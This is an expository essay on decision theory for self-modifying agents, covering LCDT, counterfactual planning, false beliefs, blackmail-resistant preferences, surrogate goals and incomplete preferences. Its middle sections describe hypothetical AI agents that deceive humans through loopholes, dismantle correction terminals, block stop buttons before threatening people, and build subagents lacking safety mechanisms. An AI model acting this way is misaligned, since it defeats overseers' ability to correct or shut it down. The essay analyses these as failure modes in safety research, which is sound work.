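All of LCDT's guarantees depend on which parts of the graph are marked as agents. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that if the graph represents a human as a collection of parts, none of which is marked as an agent, LCDT doesn't stop the agent from deceiving that human. A commenter imagined an agent that accepts that it can't influence its future self but notices that changing a few logic gates in the processor that runs that future self has useful results. Shimi and Hubinger hope that an AI system trained on human writing will learn to mark agents as people do, since people tend to see too many agents rather than too few, but they offer no method that guarantees this.

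Even correct marking would protect only people's decisions. Collman gave the example of an LCDT agent that secretly swaps what two buttons do. The agent hasn't influenced which button a person presses, but it has changed the result. Shimi replied that such an agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so overseers could catch it.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a grid game that shows a similar gap. An agent can take a long path worth 1 point or a short path worth 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An LCDT agent would do the same if its prior probability of taking the short path next were above 10%, because the person's position is not a decision.

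Under the paper's method, the agent ignores effects that go through the person's position, and it takes the long path. But the paper also warns that an agent with no incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect. In a simulated recommendation service, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without stopping it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An LCDT agent is indifferent to other agents' decisions, so it too may change them as a side effect.

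### Planning in a deliberately inaccurate model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) had already described a broader family of such designs. The agent builds a model that differs from the real world in a chosen way, finds the best action in that model, and performs the same action in reality. In one design, the agent has a stop button, but in its model pressing the button does nothing. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to prevent people from pressing it.

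In the discussion of LCDT, Holtman classed it as a planner of this kind because its graph, with arrows missing, is a deliberately inaccurate model. He thought his own models were more coherent because they change only the software the agent runs, not the physical world. In an LCDT agent's model, the kite's owner might keep moving as if holding a kite that isn't there.

Holtman rejects the objection that a clever enough agent would notice the real stop button and remove it to get more reward. He says this confuses two agents, because only the agent inside the model maximises that reward, and the button is harmless to that agent. By the rule of present standards, he is right that the real agent gains nothing directly by removing the button, but it also gains nothing directly by keeping it, so side benefits again determine what it does. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent that makes paperclips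 might take apart the terminal through which people correct its goals, because it can use the metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. In another example, the agent might threaten people to make them help it, and block the button first so that the threats work better.

Holtman's agent has a similar problem with subagents. It would build a subagent to increase its reward in the model, where safety mechanisms have no benefit, so the subagent would probably lack them. Holtman adds a mechanism that shuts the agent down if its projected power, including the subagent's, exceeds a limit. If the projection exceeds the limit only after the subagent has started, the mechanism stops the agent but not the subagent. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping subagents unsolved.

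## An agent certain of something false

Unlike an LCDT agent, which uses an inaccurate model only while it is choosing, an agent with a fixed false belief has no accurate model to use at other times. In the discussion under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, dxu imagines an agent that is rational in every respect except that its programmers have made it certain that 51 is prime, although 51 = 3 × 17. This certainty is irrational by the standard that beliefs should respond to evidence.

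The agent gives the statement H, "51 is prime", a probability of 1. Bayes' rule says how much it should believe H after seeing some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Because P(not H) is 0, the second term in the brackets disappears and the fraction equals 1, whatever the evidence is.

dxu argues that the agent would nevertheless build a successor without this certainty. The agent usually has no reason to care what its successor believes about 51. Even if it does care, it thinks that any intelligent reasoner will find out that 51 is prime, so it sees no need to write this into the successor's code. The successor then tries to factor 51 and finds 3 and 17.

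### Why the maker leaves the belief out

The maker in this example never notices its mistake. It leaves the belief out because it considers the belief true and easy to discover. The error therefore disappears if the maker writes its successor from scratch, because adding a line about 51 would take effort, but stays if the maker copies its own code and improves one part, because removing the line would take effort.

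The maker may also test the successor before handing over. Suppose the maker is initially 99% sure that the successor is sound, and the successor reports that 51 = 3 × 17. The maker thinks a sound reasoner would give this answer only once in a million tests, because of a hardware error, while a faulty one might give it once in a hundred. By these estimates, the probability that the successor is sound and gives this answer is 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001, and the probability that it is faulty and gives this answer is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The second is about a hundred times larger, so the maker is now about 99% sure that the successor is faulty. It will either scrap the successor or keep repairing it until it gives the wrong answer.

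A subagent can run into the same trouble later, because its maker is still there to check its work. If the archive program had this belief and its subagent packed 51 books into three crates of 17, the program would conclude that somebody had miscounted.

### How a forecaster rates its own forecast

An agent can also prefer its own inaccurate belief when it is less than certain. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of rain tomorrow, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A 90% forecast incurs a penalty of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the agent expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A 50% forecast incurs a penalty of 0.25 either way. The agent therefore rejects a successor that always forecasts 50%, even if the real chance is 50%.

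| Successor's forecast | Penalty the agent expects | Expected penalty if the real chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

An agent with probability p expects a successor that forecasts x to incur a penalty of p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The successor's forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when x = p. A score with this property is called strictly proper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, an agent using such a score expects its own probability to do better than any other.

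Other scores can make an agent want to change its beliefs without any evidence. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the truth. An agent that thought rain was 90% likely would expect a penalty of 0.18 from a 90% forecast and 0.10 from a 100% forecast, so it would want a successor that was certain of rain.

Most of the agents in this literature care about accuracy only as a means to good outcomes. Such an agent prefers a successor that shares its probabilities only where a difference would change what the successor does. Suppose an agent that is 90% sure of rain has to hold a book sale. Holding the sale indoors is worth 4 whatever the weather, and holding it outdoors is worth 10 if the day is dry and −10 if it rains. A successor that is 90% sure of rain would stay indoors, and so would one that is 50% sure, so the agent is indifferent between them. A successor that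 gives rain only a 10% chance would go outdoors. The agent expects this to be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so it rejects that successor.

Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, asked when someone could go on trusting a method of forming beliefs from evidence. He called a method "immodest" if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He compared the problem to choosing between consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader who trusts a magazine that ranks a rival above itself should switch to the rival, so people can stably trust only immodest methods. But a method can easily be immodest. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

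A self-modifying agent that cares about accuracy would give up any method that rated a rival above itself. It would stop if it reached an immodest method, one that rated no rival above itself, but stopping there would not be evidence that the method was good.

### Beliefs that contradict each other

An agent can discover some of its errors without looking at the world, because its beliefs conflict. dxu's agent is certain that 51 is prime, but if it can multiply 3 by 17, it should be equally certain that 51 is not prime. One of these beliefs must be wrong, so together they incur a squared penalty of 1. A successor that gave each statement a probability of 50% would incur 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whichever was true. The agent can see that this successor would be more accurate without first deciding which belief to give up. The successor could then do the multiplication and settle the question.

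The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that applies to any continuous and strictly proper score. If a set of probabilities breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them scores better in every possible state of the world. If a set already obeys those laws, no alternative scores better than it in every state.

The agent might avoid the contradiction by also denying that 3 × 17 = 51, but it would then have to deny that 17 + 17 + 17 = 51, and so on through much of arithmetic. This makes 51 a rather favourable example for dxu's argument. The archive program's certain belief that fire cannot damage vellum, by contrast, need not contradict its other beliefs. Only evidence could show that the belief is false, and because the program is certain, no evidence can change it.

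### Errors that evidence can correct

An agent that is less than certain usually has a reason to build a successor that learns. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility, by the agent's own estimates. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

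Write P(e) for the probability of a result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. The two options are then worth

- choose now: max over a of Σ P(e) EU(a | e)
- look first: Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e)

An agent that looks before choosing can pick a different act for each result. It can also pick the same act whatever the result, so it cannot expect to do worse than if it chose without looking. It expects to do better if some result would lead it to a better choice.

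In the book-sale example, an agent that chooses now stays indoors, which is worth 4. If it can see a perfect forecast first, it stays indoors when the forecast is rain and goes outdoors when it is dry, for an expected value of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. The agent would therefore give up to 0.6 for a successor that looks at the forecast.

Learning can correct the agent's view of the climate too. Suppose its 90% is an initial estimate with the same weight as ten days of observations, nine of them rainy. After n more days, r of them rainy, its forecast is (9 + r)/(10 + n). If it rains on 50 of the next 100 days, the forecast falls to 59/110, or about 54%. The agent did not expect this fall. Before the hundred days, it expected its later forecast to be exactly 90% on average, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancelled out. It accepted a successor that learns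 because it expected better decisions.

The correction can be very slow. If the agent gave its initial estimate the weight of ten million days, the same hundred days would lower its forecast only to 89.9996%. It would also reject a successor that learned faster, since by its own estimates that successor would overreact to a few dry days.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the assumptions of Good's proof. One is that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it.

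The agent must also be sure that it will respond to the evidence properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has good reason to avoid the experiment. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds without any particular rule for changing beliefs, as long as the agent regards the coming change as a legitimate way of learning. This condition is demanding for an agent choosing a successor, because the agent will welcome a learning successor only if it already approves of how the successor would learn.

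Good's theorem also fails for EDT. Skyrms describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable for people who get this offer. As in Meacham's version with transparent boxes, an EDT agent that looked would take both boxes, so looking would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, the difference between its expected payoffs from taking one box and taking both. It also wouldn't build a successor that looks.

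### Beliefs that evidence cannot correct

An agent has no reason to check a belief it holds with certainty. By its own estimates, no result could change its mind, so it would give up nothing to get evidence. The archive program, for example, would not use even one scrap of vellum to test whether vellum burns.

However, such an agent may give up its certainty for a small benefit. Suppose it scores its successor's belief about 51 by squared error. It expects a successor that is 99% sure that 51 is prime to incur a penalty of only (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001, so it would accept this successor for any benefit worth more than that. It would also expect the successor to become more certain over time. But evidence can change a probability of 99%, so the successor could multiply 3 by 17 and correct an error that the original agent never suspected.

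Some agents misread evidence in general. How an agent reads evidence depends on its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, so two agents can form opposite expectations from the same evidence. Suppose an agent has drawn nine balls from an urn without putting any back, and 3 were red and 6 were white. If it began by treating every proportion of red balls in a very large urn as equally likely, it now gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red, so it expects white. If it began certain that the urn held ten balls of each colour, it concludes that 7 of the remaining 11 are red, so it expects red.

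The more often something has happened, the less a counter-inductor expects it to happen again. It treats the whole world like the second urn, except that the balls never run out. After s sunrises and d dark mornings, an ordinary learner might put the chance of another sunrise at (s + 1)/(s + d + 2), while a counter-inductor puts it at (d + 1)/(s + d + 2). After 98 sunrises and no dark mornings, the ordinary learner gives another sunrise a 99% chance, and the counter-inductor gives it 1%.

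By then the counter-inductor's method has failed almost every morning, which the agent takes as a sign that the method is about to succeed. If someone offers it a patch that installs the ordinary rule, it reasons that the rule has worked for months and so is about to fail.

Good's theorem still applies to the counter-inductor, so the agent values free evidence. It would give its successor better instruments, provided the successor interpreted the readings as it does. Those instruments would tend to make the successor's forecasts worse. The counter-inductor would consider a successor that learned in the ordinary way as unreliable as the prisoner with the worm in his brain.

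A small amount of doubt would let the agent recover. Suppose it begins with a 1% probability that the world behaves as the ordinary rule predicts, and 99% that it behaves as the counter-inductive rule predicts. The chance of seeing n sunrises in a row is 1/(n + 1) under the ordinary rule and 1/(n + 1)! under the other, so n sunrises multiply the odds in favour of the ordinary rule by n!. After seven sunrises, the odds are 5,040 to 99, and the agent is about 98% sure of the ordinary rule. A full counter-inductor never recovers because it too has assigned a probability of 0, in this case to a whole way of learning (the ordinary rule) rather than to a single fact.

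### Several settings that each approve of themselves

Yudkowsky (2016) calls a feature of an agent a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom* if it can take several incompatible settings, and an agent with any one of them will, other things being equal, choose only successors with the same setting. The counter-inductor's prior behaves this way. Yudkowsky's main example is an agent's goals, which it keeps for the same reason that the archive program refused the book-burning patch. He also includes priors, and decision theories such as Son-of-CDT and UDT.

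Yudkowsky contrasts these features with faults such as playing poker badly, failing to understand general relativity, or crashing when shown a picture of a dolphin. A self-improving agent can be expected to fix such faults without special help, because they hinder it by its own standards. Greater intelligence alone gives it no similar reason to change its goals or its prior. He gives this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied decision theory and priors rather than computer vision.

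Yudkowsky says that an agent with a prior wants its copies to have the same prior, or a version of it updated on evidence. This seems to conflict with dxu's claim that the certainty about 51 would disappear, but a bad prior is much more likely to be passed on to a successor than an isolated false belief. The maker can leave out its belief about 51 because it thinks the successor will work out the answer from the rest of what it knows. But the maker has to supply some prior, because a successor without one could not interpret evidence, and by the maker's own estimates its present prior is the best available.

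Priors less strange than the counter-inductor's can also be bad. Yudkowsky's example is an agent vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous benefit in return. If the probability the agent assigns to such a promise doesn't fall fast enough as the promised benefit grows, a big enough promise will always persuade it to pay. The agent considers paying a good bet, so it would think a successor that refused was missing an opportunity.

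Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a reply to Yudkowsky that these features won't correct themselves. But he thought designers might not need to get every setting right at the start. They could build a system that wants to defer to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach after reflection, and that would replace its temporary prior or decision theory with one people endorsed. Designers already need ways to make a system defer to people about values, and Christiano expected the same techniques to work here. He was not convinced that a flawed temporary prior would lead to disaster before it was replaced, and said that problems such as Pascal's mugging didn't seem to come up in the kind of system he had in mind.

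Christiano's proposal changes what the agent wants, so that it no longer judges a new prior only by the old one's forecasts. The agent still has to use the old prior to work out what people would endorse. The old prior should be good enough for this if it is only somewhat wrong, as with the agent that began 90% sure of rain. But the more often people told a counter-inductor to learn in the ordinary way, the more confidently it would expect them to say something else next time, even if it sincerely wanted to defer to them.

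## A preference that invites threats, and irrationality worth acquiring

An agent usually keeps its goals, just as a counter-inductor keeps its prior. But dxu, who imagined the agent that was certain 51 is prime, also describes an agent that would delete one of its preferences. This agent wants as many paperclips as possible, but if a certain string of 64 letters and digits ever appears on a printed page, it counts that as a loss of 10,000.

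This preference is merely odd, like the dislike of blue bindings, but it defeats itself because having it makes the printing more likely. There are about 10⁷⁷ strings of this kind, so hardly anybody would print this one by chance. dxu argues that the only plausible reason to print it is to threaten the agent, after reading its utility function. If the agent no longer minded the string being printed, blackmailers would have nothing to gain by printing it.

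Suppose the agent expects a 1% chance of the printing if it keeps the preference, and a 0.001% chance if it deletes it. The expected losses are

- keep: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100
- delete: 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1

Deletion is therefore worth 99.9 to the agent, plus any paperclips it would otherwise have given to blackmailers. The agent values both by its present preferences, so its current dislike of the string leads it to delete that dislike.

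The agent cannot protect its paperclips in the same way. If it stopped caring about them, nobody would threaten to destroy them, but it would also stop making them. Deleting a preference helps only if the threats it attracts do more harm than the agent prevents by acting on it.

### When deleting the preference fails

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a blackmailer copied the agent's code last week, will rely on that copy, and will print the string if the agent refuses to pay 500 paperclips. If the agent keeps the preference, it will pay, so it expects to lose 0.01 × 500 = 5 paperclips. A successor that didn't mind the string would refuse, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 by the current agent's preferences. A CDT agent therefore keeps the preference, much as it refused the patch in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher read its original code.

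The same calculation applies if the blackmailer can see the new code but can't understand it, or suspects a trick. The agent has to change what blackmailers believe about its preferences, so it would spend resources on a way to prove the deletion.

Deleting the preference also fails if the event is likely to happen anyway. Anyone who prints the web page with dxu's comment will print the string. Suppose there is a 60% chance of this, and the agent can prevent it by giving up 50 paperclips. If it keeps the preference, it loses those 50 plus an expected 100 from blackmail. If it deletes the preference, nobody prevents the printing, and the expected loss is 6,000 paperclips.

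Yudkowsky (2017) had already considered deliberately giving an AI system a preference like this. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* describes a system whose goals represent human values so completely that, if an error reversed their sign, it would seek the worst possible outcome for people. Its designers might add a rule that the worst thing is a piece of paper with a certain string on it. After a reversal, the system would fill the universe with such paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Blackmailers would also threaten to print the string instead of threatening to harm people.

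Yudkowsky rejects this idea because the system would leave the rule out of its successor, for the same reason as dxu's agent. He suggests designers could instead pick an event that people don't care about but that would probably happen at least once. The system would then have a reason to keep the rule, though the designers would have to weight it low enough that the system didn't spend all its effort preventing the event.

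### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Other people's reactions can also give an agent a reason to acquire a new trait. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother who can tell when her child is lying offers to pay for lunch if the child self-modifies to find eating animals repulsive. The child decides that lunch isn't worth the change, but might have accepted a larger reward.

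In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a more urgent case, which he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber orders the man to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the man's children. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't describe his car, but if the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

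Before the robber can stop him, the man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because a man in this state is unlikely to write down a number plate.

A self-modifying agent could write itself a patch with the same effect. The robber has to know about the change, as the blackmailer did, or he will carry on as before. Before installing the patch, the agent should also set it to expire, because its irrational successor might never choose to remove it.

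### A theory can be true even if it pays to become irrational

Parfit applies the Self-interest Theory to these cases. It holds that the rational act is the one that will be best for the person who does it. On this theory, the man should take the drug, even though it will make him act irrationally for a while. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, because taking the drug and burning the man's manuscripts under its influence are separate acts, and the theory can count the first as rational and the second as irrational.

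Parfit also considers the possibility that everybody would be better off believing some theory other than the Self-interest Theory. The Self-interest Theory would then imply that people should try to stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory "self-effacing" and argues that it could still be true, because the benefits of believing a theory are not evidence for it. This supports the philosophers who say that a CDT agent's wish to rewrite itself doesn't refute CDT.

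Some useful irrationality is permanent. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who believes that her interests consist entirely of her own happiness. Her strongest desire, however, is for her books to be as good as possible, so she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. By her own standard, this overwork is irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall, so she would refuse a patch that weakened the desire. Unlike the counter-inductor, she knows that she is irrational in this way, and she accepts it because the desire that causes it also makes her happier.

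### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that acts like Kate's could be rational. His main example was keeping a promise when you would gain by breaking it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. A "constrained maximiser" is disposed to act morally towards people with the same disposition, even when it could get more by cheating them. Gauthier argues that acquiring this disposition is rational because of the benefits it brings in dealings with such people, and that acting on it is then rational too.

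The Prisoner's Dilemma from the CDT agent's game against its copy shows how this could benefit an agent. Suppose everybody else cooperates with people they trust and defects against the rest. A person who keeps agreements gets 2, while one who plans to break them gets 3 if the others are fooled and 1 if they aren't. If c is the chance of fooling them, the cheat expects 3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c, which is less than 2 whenever c is below 50%. Gauthier thought people were "translucent" enough for honesty to be the better disposition. An agent whose code others can read would have even less chance of fooling them.

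Gauthier and Parfit agree that an agent in this position should make itself trustworthy. They disagree about whether it is rational for the agent to keep its word later, when doing so sets back its aim. On the standard theory, as MacIntosh (2022) describes it, an act is rational only if it advances the agent's aim. Gauthier says an act can also be rational if forming the intention to do it advances the aim by leading other agents to help.

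Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this with a story about two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The other escapes slavery by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then the man with the bomb briefly forgets that the other ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. If the other acts on his disposition, they both die.

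Gauthier at first accepted that refusing the coconut was rational, because the man had good reason to acquire the disposition. He later held that refusing was rational only if the man still had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition would then have benefited him overall, so Gauthier's revised view would still imply that the man should refuse and die, even though his rescuers were minutes away.

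Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. But then he could no longer defend keeping every promise. Someone who could break a promise quickly and in secret would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

Parfit also changes the robbery so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man's crazy acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows that threats are useless. The man still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning them is rational, as it is on Gauthier's view, because it results from a beneficial disposition.

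In another argument, about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, the acts the policy requires cannot be irrational. David Lewis thought it could be rational to form the intention to retaliate but not to carry it out. Parfit sides with Lewis. He argues that such a policy can succeed through the intention or disposition alone, and that the harmful acts that follow from it are unwelcome side effects.

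Parfit's position seems stronger, but the dispute hardly matters for predicting what an agent will install. It matters more if the agent can rewrite itself again. An agent that judged each rewrite by the standard theory would stop ignoring threats as soon as it heard about the coconut. Anyone who could read its code would foresee this and threaten it anyway. To benefit from the disposition, the agent has to give up the power to remove it, or change its values so that it no longer wants to.

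### Surrogate goals

An agent that ignores threats may suffer badly if somebody carries one out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving blackmailers something harmless to threaten instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her if she doesn't pay him. She changes her utility function so that she also wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares enough about this, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life.

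Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of paying Bob 50 when he makes a threat. Otherwise the negotiation fails and he carries out the threat. If Alice counts her death as a loss of 1,000, her expected loss from a threat against her life is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145. Her expected loss from a threat to make the sphere is only 0.9 × 50 = 45 by her original values, which give no weight to spheres. Bob expects the same payment either way. The surrogate goal makes a failed negotiation much less harmful, but it doesn't stop the extortion.

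Baumann describes several conditions for this to work. The surrogate should be something that rarely occurs except as a threat, so that Alice doesn't devote her effort to opposing the platinum industry. Bob also has to believe that she cares about it. If he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before, and she will be no worse off than if she had never changed. Alice can announce the change more easily before she makes it, because afterwards she will want to hide a goal that could attract threats.

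The surrogate should also leave threats about as attractive to Bob as they were before. If spheres are easier to make than murders are to commit, he will threaten Alice more often. If the surrogate makes threats less profitable, he may punish her for adopting it, to discourage the change, by harming something she already cares about. Baumann admits this balance is hard to achieve, since the price of platinum can change. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he adds that perhaps neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

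Once Alice has made the change, she faces the same problem as dxu's agent, because she now minds the sphere. If she minds it more than death, she would rather Bob went back to threatening her life, so she has a reason to delete the surrogate goal. If she minds the two equally, deleting the goal gains her nothing, but she could add a third goal to draw threats away from both.

Baumann suggests that the agent could make itself value keeping its new utility function, although this might also block useful changes later. Another option is a surrogate goal that stays dormant until someone threatens the agent. Until then the agent has its original goals, which give it no apparent reason to remove the trigger. A UDT agent could avoid the problem without changing its goals. It would respond to threats about spheres as it does to threats against its life, and it would keep to this policy because the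 policy affects which threats people make.

### Safe Pareto improvements

People can also keep their own goals and give a surrogate goal to a delegate. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of making an AI agent care about preventing money from being burned. It treats surrogate goals as a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player at least as well off as before.

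*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the general idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or let the other country have it. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, there is a war.

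The countries could instead instruct their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The new game then looks exactly like the old one to the commissions, but the results for the countries are different (Aliceland's payoff first):

| What the commissions do | With armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
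| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries need to assume only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The countries don't need to know how likely a clash is. If each commission demanded the desert with probability 1/4, the game's only symmetric equilibrium, they would clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

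Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could stay armed and invade, gaining 5 while the other lost 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players that act through computer programs. If the players' default choices would clash, the programs can replace the bad outcome with one that is at least as good for everybody.

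Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions can't make further commitments or delegate the decision again, but a self-modifying representative could do both. If Aliceland's commission visibly stopped minding a clash, it would always demand the desert, and Bobbesia's commission would do best to give way. Aliceland's commission would gain from this change, judged by its current instructions. If both commissions rewrote themselves before either saw what the other had done, they would always clash, though under the new instructions each country would still get 1 instead of −3. The new instructions remain safe if each commission would rewrite itself in the same way in both games, but this is a stronger assumption than that they would make the same demands.

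## An agent that leaves some options unranked

The agents discussed so far could rank any two outcomes, even if their rankings were odd or changed over time. An agent has incomplete preferences if it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. This is irrational under expected utility theory because completeness is one of its axioms. Researchers disagree about whether a self-modifying agent would fill in the missing rankings. The answer matters in practice because one proposal for stopping AI systems from resisting shutdown relies on their preferences staying incomplete.

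### Unranked options are not equally good

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses a small improvement to one option to tell whether an agent is indifferent between two options or leaves them unranked. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it has an extra dollar in it. But someone with no preference between receiving a Fabergé egg (A) and getting back a long-lost wedding album (B) might still have none when a dollar is added to the egg (A+). Such an agent prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either.

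No utility function can describe these preferences. If unranked options had equal utility, A and A+ would each have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, but the agent prefers A+ to A.

Gaps like this can arise when an agent cares about several things and has no exact way to weigh them against each other. Thornley gives the example of someone who scores careers for love and money. Career A scores 0 for love and 10 for money, career A+ scores 0 and 11, and career B scores 10 and 0. The person thinks love should count for between 40% and 60% of the total.

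| | Love 40%, money 60% | Love 60%, money 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |

A+ beats A at both weightings, but B loses to both of them at one weighting and beats both at the other.

An agent like this can lose a dollar for nothing. It may swap A+ for B, since it doesn't rank them, and then swap B for A. Its preferences allow each swap but don't require either, whereas Omohundro's circular traveller prefers each city to the one before it. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness when he tried to derive expected utility theory from the need to avoid losses.

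### Internal parties with vetoes

The agent can avoid this loss by keeping what it has unless it is offered something it prefers. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that such an agent behaves like a committee of internal parties, each with its own utility function and a veto. In the career example, each column of the table could be a party. An agent with A+ keeps it because the party that cares more about money vetoes B.

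Vetoes also block gains. Suppose the agent has A and can swap A for B, and then B for A+. The same party vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps A when it could have had A+.

Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that the parties would do something about this. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the parties gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. (The "subagents" in both titles are internal parties, not separate agents.)

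Suppose one of two changes will become available, each with probability 1/2. One is worth +3 to the first party and −1 to the second, and the other is worth −1 to the first and +3 to the second. Without a contract, the party that would lose vetoes whichever change comes up, and both get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either change, each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. Under the rule of present standards, the agent should therefore bind itself to accept either change, and its successor will rank both changes above leaving things alone.

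The parties have to sign before they know which change is coming, because once they know, one of them would rather keep its veto. A party that assigns probability p to the change that favours it expects 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 from the contract, so it signs only if p is above 1/4. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that parties with different beliefs may find no contract they would all sign, although the parties could then also bet with each other.

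Their own example is about two people sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David have a few chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either of those. Pepperoni is therefore their A+, mushroom their A and anchovy their B. John could agree to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

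This contract may be unfair if one swap comes up more often than the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and an 80% chance that they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, but David expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so he refuses.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/4, the chance of ending up with anchovy stays at 80%. The other 20% moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and John and David each expect to gain 0.2.

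They argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever an agent has a trio of options like A, A+ and B. The agent would keep binding itself until no such trio was left, and a utility function could then describe its preferences. They present this as a sketch, not a full proof, and note a tension between the parties being far-sighted when they sign the contract and short-sighted when they accept or veto each swap. A far-sighted designer might have set up a short-sighted agent, or the parties could value each pizza partly for what they might later swap it for.

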